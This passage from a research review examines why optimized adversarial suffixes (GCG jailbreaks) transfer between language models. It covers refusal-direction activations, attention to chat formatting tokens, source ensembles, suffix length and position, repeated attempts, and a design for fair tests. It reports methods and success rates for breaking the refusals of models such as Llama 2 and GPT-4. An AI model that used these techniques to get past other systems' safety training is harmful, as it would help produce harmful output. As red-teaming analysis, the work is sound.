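| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Request's own activation of refusal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 | −1.26 |

A larger push was associated with more success on all four models. One extra standard deviation of push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen and about 3 on Llama 3.2. The orthogonal shift predicted success on all four models by itself, but when the analysis included the other two quantities, its effect was small and changed sign between models. On Vicuna, the request itself mattered most. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests explained at most about 5% of the variation.

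The first four columns describe universality, because each suffix was tested on the model that produced it. Only the last column describes transfer, and in it the push multiplied the odds of success by about 4. So few suffixes transferred in the other direction, from Qwen to Llama 3.2, that none of the effects was statistically significant. One pair of models is weak evidence for a general account of transfer.

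The push is also hard to use as a predictor because it is measured in the model under attack, and an attacker who cannot see the target's activations cannot calculate it there. It may also be partly a result of success, since a suffix that stops a model from refusing should weaken the activity that accompanies refusal. To test whether the push is a cause, Ball and colleagues changed GCG's loss to reward a larger push on Llama 3.2. The share of suffix and request combinations that worked rose from 1.38% to 2.14% at the best of six settings, but fell below 1.38% with the two strongest rewards. The push seems to contribute to universality, but the team tested this on only one model.

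Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. Similarity between the models cannot explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. Angell and colleagues averaged over the two directions, so their main result would not show the difference. It probably arose because Qwen was the easiest of the four models to break and Llama 3.2 the hardest. Searching on a resistant model might also produce suffixes with a stronger push, but this comparison cannot show whether it did.

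### How a suffix drowns out the request

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied, mainly in Gemma-2-2B, how a suffix takes effect through attention, the part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Between the user's message and the answer, a chat model reads a few fixed formatting tokens that mark the change of speaker. When the team blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens, almost every successful attack failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to the answer only occasionally made an attack fail.

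They also ran the test in reverse, pairing failed attacks with successful ones on the same request and copying the successful attack's attention output at the formatting tokens into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. A suffix seems to have most of its effect at these tokens, just before the answer begins.

GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much to the last formatting token as other kinds of added text, and the harmful request's own contribution almost disappeared. This could explain the push, because if little information about the request reaches the point where the answer starts, the activations there should look less like those for a harmful request. Handwritten jailbreaks did not dominate to the same degree, so results from mixed jailbreak prompts may not apply to suffixes.

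More universal suffixes dominated more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 350 suffixes. The team measured this at a layer it had chosen using separate requests. The relationship also held among attacks that ended in refusal, so dominance is not merely a by-product of success. Weakening the strongest attention links from the user's message to the formatting tokens cut GCG's success rate from about 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models, and slightly reduced the models' ordinary performance.

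All of this evidence is about universality within a model. A suffix that dominates any request on Gemma might do the same on other models, but model families differ in their formatting tokens and in how they learned to use attention. Researchers would still have to test whether a suffix's dominance on its source model predicts its success on others.

### Predicting transfer from a parent model

*One Leak Away* tried to predict transfer from the source model alone, though only to close relatives. The study fine-tuned each of several chat models on five datasets of general instructions, code or math, producing five descendants per model, and made GCG prompts on the original, or parent. It then trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to predict from the parent's activations whether a prompt would also work on a descendant. The probes were trained on data from four descendants and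 tested on the fifth.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the probes were about 75% accurate or better from around the 15th layer onward, even when the fifth descendant was fine-tuned on math and the others were not. But a prompt counted as transferable only if it worked on both parent and descendant. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from recognizing prompts that already failed on the parent, which is much easier than predicting what fine-tuning will change.

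The team also used the probes to guide an attack. The guided attack, a gradient-based search on Llama-2-7B-Chat, transferred to the five descendants 57% of the time on average, compared with 24% for ordinary GCG. This suggests that the activations hold information an attacker can use. However, the guided attack also replaced GCG's usual goal of an agreeable opening with a measure of success taken from the parent's activations, so the transfer probes may not account for all of the improvement.

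In a defense from the same study, a developer secretly rearranges and rescales the parent's parameters before fine-tuning, without changing its output for any input. Any suffix that breaks the parent must also break this copy, yet the guided attack's success on descendants fell from 67–89% to 18–31% across four families. The protection must come from the fine-tuning, which can take a different course from the altered starting point. Descendants therefore don't simply inherit a weakness, and even models with functionally identical parents can differ greatly in which suffixes break them.

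### Diverse sources or close ones

These measurements suggest using source models close to the target, while the theory suggests using sources that differ from one another. *One Leak Away* comes closest to comparing these approaches directly. It tests GCG attacks made on each target's parent and attacks made jointly on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. The table gives average transfer to five descendants of each parent.

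| Parent of the targets | GCG on the parent | GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 17.2% | 19.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 17.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 24.4% | 9.8% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 39.6% | 21.8% |

The parent was the better source for six of the eight families, much as in the tests on merged models. In the Llama-2-7B row, both attacks used the parent, and adding Vicuna helped. In every other row, the number of sources and their closeness to the target changed together. The table also provides little evidence about diversity, because this version of Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2.

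The two recommendations are compatible because they suit attackers who know different amounts about the target. In the earlier calculation, q is each source's correlation with the target and r is the sources' correlation with one another. The average loss of four varied sources with q = 0.4 and r = 0.2 has a correlation of 0.63 with the target's loss, and it takes 16 such sources to match a single close relative with q = 0.8. An attacker who knows the target's parent therefore has little reason to collect distant models. Without that knowledge, the attacker cannot pick out a close relative, but a varied set at least makes it more likely that some source resembles the target.

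Sources can be close to the target and also differ from one another, but only up to a point. Since the average's correlation with the target, q√N_eff, cannot exceed 1, r has a lower limit:

$$r \ge \frac{Nq^2 - 1}{N-1}$$

If four source models each have a correlation of 0.8 with the target, their correlation with one another must be at least 0.52 on average. The most useful ensemble for a known target would be models that are related to it but differ from one another about as much as this limit allows. Schaeffer and colleagues' eight "highly similar" vision-language models nearly fit this description, and images optimized against them usually transferred to a ninth version.

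None of these studies measured similarity and ensemble size together. Angell et al. and Ball et al. used one source at a time, and *One Leak Away* compared a single fixed pair. The values of q and r for optimized suffixes are therefore unknown. Researchers could estimate them by scoring one large set of suffixes on many models, then building ensembles of equal size that differ in how closely the sources resemble the target and each other.

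## Other causes of better transfer, and how to tell them apart

Adding source models to an attack usually also makes the search take more computation, reach a given stage later, or leave the attacker with more suffixes to try. Any of these can improve transfer, and one team raised average transfer by about 30 percentage points with a single source model. A gain is evidence for source ensembles only if these other causes can't explain it.

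### Stopping sooner and choosing better

Zou and colleagues tracked transfer during their four-model search. In the first half, the loss on the source models fell steeply and success on black-box models rose. In the second half, the loss flattened out and success on the black-box models declined, which they interpreted as a sign of overfitting to the source models. This was a single run, so part of the decline may be noise. But the theory predicts a similar decline, because late in a search the easiest remaining improvements may exploit peculiarities of the source models.

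Comparisons after a fixed number of steps are therefore hard to interpret. A loss summed over four models is harder to reduce than a loss on one, so the four-model search may be near its peak transfer when the one-model search is already past its own. The ensemble would then look better even if stopping the one-model search sooner would have worked just as well. Zou and colleagues kept the suffix with the lowest loss from each run, which tends to favor late suffixes.

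The rule for picking a suffix can greatly affect how well it transfers. Xiao and colleagues ran many short searches on Llama 2 and chose one of the resulting suffixes. When they chose by average loss on the source model, the suffix succeeded on an average of 57.0% of requests across seven other models. When they also considered how many training requests each suffix handled and how it did on the hardest ones, the average was 69.7%. Neither rule used any information from the target models.

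### Length

Nurlanov and colleagues varied the length of suffixes optimized on Llama 2. Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama 2, but those of 5 to 20 tokens transferred significantly better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini. A longer suffix gives the search more ways to fit the source model. In the learning-theory bound, the possible gap between source and population grows roughly with the square root of the suffix length, so it is about 3.5 times as large for 60 tokens as for 5.

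The evidence on string length is mixed. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that strings of 100 tokens did better than those of 50 or 20, but doesn't specify whether this means success on the source model or on others. Zou and colleagues' long string of three joined suffixes, which helped on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, also lowered success on PaLM-2 from 36.1% to 14.4%. GPT-4 more often failed to understand the longer input and asked for clarification, so a long string can evidently fail by confusing the target model as well as by overfitting.

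Suffix length doesn't explain why Nurlanov and colleagues' suffixes transferred better when optimized on several source models than on one. The suffixes averaged 20.0 Llama 2 tokens with several sources and 20.2 with one.

### Position in the prompt

An attacker can also put the optimized string before the request, as a prefix. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tested GCG with both positions on five open models, using 100 requests. The better position varied among the source models. Prefixes succeeded more often on Qwen2.5 (60% against 45%), and suffixes succeeded more often on Mistral (94% against 71%).

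For transfer, they counted a request as broken if the string worked in either position, which gives the attacker two attempts. They also report how much the second attempt adds, and subtracting that gives the rate for one attempt. The table averages these one-attempt rates over the four other source models.

| Target | Prefix, used as a prefix | Suffix, used as a suffix | Suffix, tried in both positions |
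|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 52% | 21% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 32% | 36% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 12% | 15% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Trying the same suffixes before the request as well as after it tripled their success rate on Vicuna, with no change to the source models or the search, but made almost no difference on Qwen and Llama 2. The success rates don't exclude requests that each target would answer without an attack, so some of Vicuna's vulnerability may have little to do with the suffixes.

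The position of the adversarial string also differs between papers that seem comparable. Xiao and colleagues call their strings suffixes, but the prompt format they describe puts them before the request. Position may also affect how the strings work. Eddoubi and colleagues found that when a prefix succeeded on Llama 2, most layers attended more to the request than to the prefix. The dominance over the request that Ben-Tov and colleagues measured may therefore be specific to suffixes.

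### More suffixes, more chances

If k suffixes each work on a share p of requests, independently of one another, the any-of-several success rate is

$$P(\text{at least one of } k) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Five suffixes that each succeed 20% of the time therefore reach 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

A set of suffixes usually does worse than this because the suffixes tend to succeed on the same easy requests. Suppose each suffix works 35% of the time on the easy half of the requests and 5% of the time on the hard half. The average is still 20%, but at least one of five suffixes works on 88% of the easy half and 23% of the hard half, or about 56% overall. If all five work on exactly the same requests, the rate stays at 20%.

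Chouldechova and colleagues drew repeated answers from one model to 100 harmful prompts. Making the model's word choice more random greatly changed this spread of success across the prompts, and so how much an attacker could gain by trying again. It hardly changed the average success of a single answer, except at the highest settings.

Suffixes that were each optimized against a different source model may also succeed on different requests. Together they may then succeed on more requests than an equal number from one model, even if no single suffix transfers better. This would benefit an attacker with many attempts, but it would not show that optimizing one suffix against several models helps.

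#### One hundred suffixes from a pool

Rajput and Subramanyam trained a suffix generator on a pool of suffixes made on three model families. They report how its success rate against Llama-2-13B-Chat changes with the number of suffixes drawn. The last column shows the success rate expected if each attempt were independent, calculated from their 5% rate for one suffix.

| Suffixes tried per request | Measured success | Expected if independent |
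|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The 5% comes from 100 requests, and the true rate could easily be 2% or 11%, so the last column is rough. Even so, most of the 96% evidently comes from the number of attempts. The paper's main comparison sets the 96% against 22% for ordinary GCG, which is listed without repeated sampling. A single generated suffix did worse than GCG, though GCG had the advantage of running on the target model.

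The same problem affects the paper's evidence that a mixed pool helps. The 45% success rate on GPT-4o (95% interval 36% to 55%) also took 100 generated suffixes per request. Drawing 100 suffixes directly from the pool succeeded on 32% of requests (24% to 42%). An older generator, AmpleGCG-Plus, succeeded on 1% when its training suffixes came from Llama 2 alone and 22% when they also came from Vicuna and Guanaco. Every test used 100 attempts per request, so the rise from 1% to 22% is evidence that more sources can help.

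But the gain could have come from either slightly better suffixes or a more varied set, because a 45% success rate from 100 independent attempts requires each suffix to work on only about 0.6% of requests. About three quarters of the pool's suffixes were also made on one small Gemma model. Comparing the pool with one of the same size made only on Gemma would have shown what the other two families added.

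More attempts also give a judge more chances to mistake a failure for a success. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed answers, and its errors are independent, 100 attempts at a request the model always refuses have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success.

### Large gains with one source model

Ordinary GCG pushes the source model towards one exact opening. A model that would comply might word its answer differently, and some of the optimization then goes into forcing the wording. Yang and colleagues relaxed this requirement and changed the prompt to tell the model how to begin. Average success on seven other models rose from 18.4% to 50.3% with Llama-3-8B as the only source, and from 20.5% to 49.9% with Llama 2 as the only source.

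Most of the increase was on models that were already fairly easy to attack. With Llama 3 as the source, the average success rate on Qwen2, Yi-1.5, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 rose from 30% to 77%. On Llama 2, Gemma and GPT-4, it rose from 3% to 15%. Success on Llama 3 itself also rose, from 31.5% to 85.2%, so part of the improvement in transfer may come from a better search.

The new prompt wording seems to account for most of the gain. Average transfer from Llama 3 was 44.8% with the new wording alone and 14.1%, below ordinary GCG, with the relaxed loss alone. Xiao and colleagues' results also suggest this. Their prompts used the same kind of wording for every method, and with Llama 2 as the source, Yang and colleagues' method beat ordinary GCG by only 7 points (59.1% against 52.5%), compared with 29 points in the original paper.

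The wording probably works by making the optimized string more effective. Zou and colleagues had tested a similar instruction without any optimized string, and it raised success only from 1.8% to 5.7% on GPT-3.5 and from 8.0% to 13.1% on GPT-4. It had no effect on the Claude models or PaLM-2.

The relaxed loss did matter for one resistant target. When Yang and colleagues made the loss cover more of the opening, success on Llama 2 fell from 21% to 2.5%, while success on Qwen2 stayed near 87%. They found that models differ in small formatting details, such as line breaks and bold type. A loss that covers these details overfits the suffix to its source model by rewarding it for matching that model's formatting.

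*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2024) added a term to the loss that targets the model's internal refusal mechanism. Success on Llama 3 rose from 2% to over 56%. The same suffixes worked on 86% of requests to GPT-3.5, 36% to GPT-4 and 22% to GPT-4o. Ball and colleagues later tried rewarding suffixes for pushing the model away from refusal. The effect was much smaller, but they measured success on new requests to the same model.

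The refusal paper also reports that ordinary GCG suffixes can transfer well when optimized on one model for one request. Among 50 suffixes made on Llama 2, the best results were success on 86% of requests to Mistral, 56% to Vicuna and 50% to GPT-3.5. If success rates varied between suffixes with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 50 would typically score about 22 points above the average. An attacker would have to try many suffixes on the target to find the best one.

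Xiao and colleagues improved transfer by running many short searches, without changing the loss that guides each step. With Llama 2 as the source and the same total number of steps, average transfer rose from 52.5% to 69.7%, and the search took 195 minutes instead of 471. They tested a single final suffix on each target, so extra attempts can't explain the gain. Success rose by 37 percentage points on GPT-3.5, but only from 5.8% to 7.2% on Gemma.

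Given these results, a single search on one model is too weak a baseline for a source ensemble. An attacker with enough compute to search on four models could instead run several searches on one model and choose carefully among the resulting suffixes.

### What a fair test would need

A test could use four families of four open models each, with three kinds of source set: single models, whole families, and mixed sets with one model from each family. If every model appears equally often in each kind of set, an unusually good source model cannot favor one kind over another. Comparing single models with whole families shows the effect of adding more models from the same family. Comparing whole families with mixed sets shows the effect of variety, because both contain four models. All the searches would have to use a method that works across tokenizers.

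Researchers should choose the targets before they see any results, and should include both easy and resistant models from other families. A target that every attack breaks can't be used to rank attacks. Rajput and Subramanyam make this point about the 100% success they report on three recent open models, including Olmo-3.1-32B.

Researchers should give every source set the same total computation. For single models, they should test both one long search and several shorter ones within that total. The suffix's length and position and the wording of the prompt must also stay the same. To choose when to stop and which suffix to keep, researchers could use an additional open model that is neither a source nor a target. They should also report success on the source models.

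The main result should be the average success of a single suffix. Counting an attack as successful if any of several suffixes works gives a useful second result, provided every source set supplies the same number of suffixes.

Each search needs to be repeated with different random seeds, and the number of repeats depends on how much the results vary between runs. In Yang and colleagues' three runs of ordinary GCG on Llama 3, success on GPT-3.5 had a standard deviation of 17.9 points. With that much variation, a test would need about 50 runs per source set to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. If the standard deviation were 4 points, three or four runs per set would be enough. Zou and colleagues' 13-point gain on GPT-3.5 from adding Guanaco is smaller than the 17.9-point standard deviation in Yang and colleagues' runs.

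The same strict judge should score every answer, because the measured gap between two attacks can depend on the judge. Rajput and Subramanyam scored their attack and a rival on the same requests with two classifiers. With the first, their attack scored 85% and the rival 28%, a lead of 57 points. With the second, the scores were 97% and 65%, a lead of 32 points.

The test should also subtract each target's success rate without an attack, because the choice of requests can change the results greatly. The same strings from Yang and colleagues succeeded on 13.5% of one set of requests to GPT-4 and 59.4% of another. The rate for ordinary GCG strings also rose, from 5.8% to 28.1%, which suggests that GPT-4 was more willing to answer the second set even without an attack. Testing a random string of the same length would show how often any odd text succeeds.

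The confidence intervals should reflect variation between runs as well as between requests. An interval based on 400 requests and one suffix can be narrow even when a second run would give a very different rate.

The table compares the main studies against these conditions. It leaves out whether the targets were fixed in advance, which is hard to check afterwards.

| Study | Conditions it met | Main weaknesses |
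|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Same targets and requests for both source sets; rates without an attack reported | Better of two suffixes compared with a single one; unequal computation; number and variety changed together |
| Nurlanov and colleagues | Every combination of three source models; same limit on attempts; a judge that requires relevant answers | Longer searches for ensembles; up to 20 attempts per request; apparently only 41 requests |
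| Meade and colleagues | Three suffixes per source set; rate without an attack subtracted; 13 open targets | No ensemble of unrelated models; many suffixes weak on their own sources |
| Zhe and colleagues, test with merged sources | Equal total computation | Some sources probably shared fine-tuned models with the targets |
| Xu and colleagues | Every combination of three source models | Readable templates instead of suffixes; the three-source search failed on one of its own sources |
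| Schaeffer and colleagues | Attacks that worked on all their sources; targets known to be breakable | Images instead of text; larger sets of related sources also contained closer relatives of the target |
| Rajput and Subramanyam | Equal numbers of suffixes; one judge; intervals for GPT-4o | Sources attacked separately; no pool of equal size from one source |

Applying Meade and colleagues' careful measurement to the varied ensembles that Nurlanov and colleagues tested would take a lot of computation but no new method.
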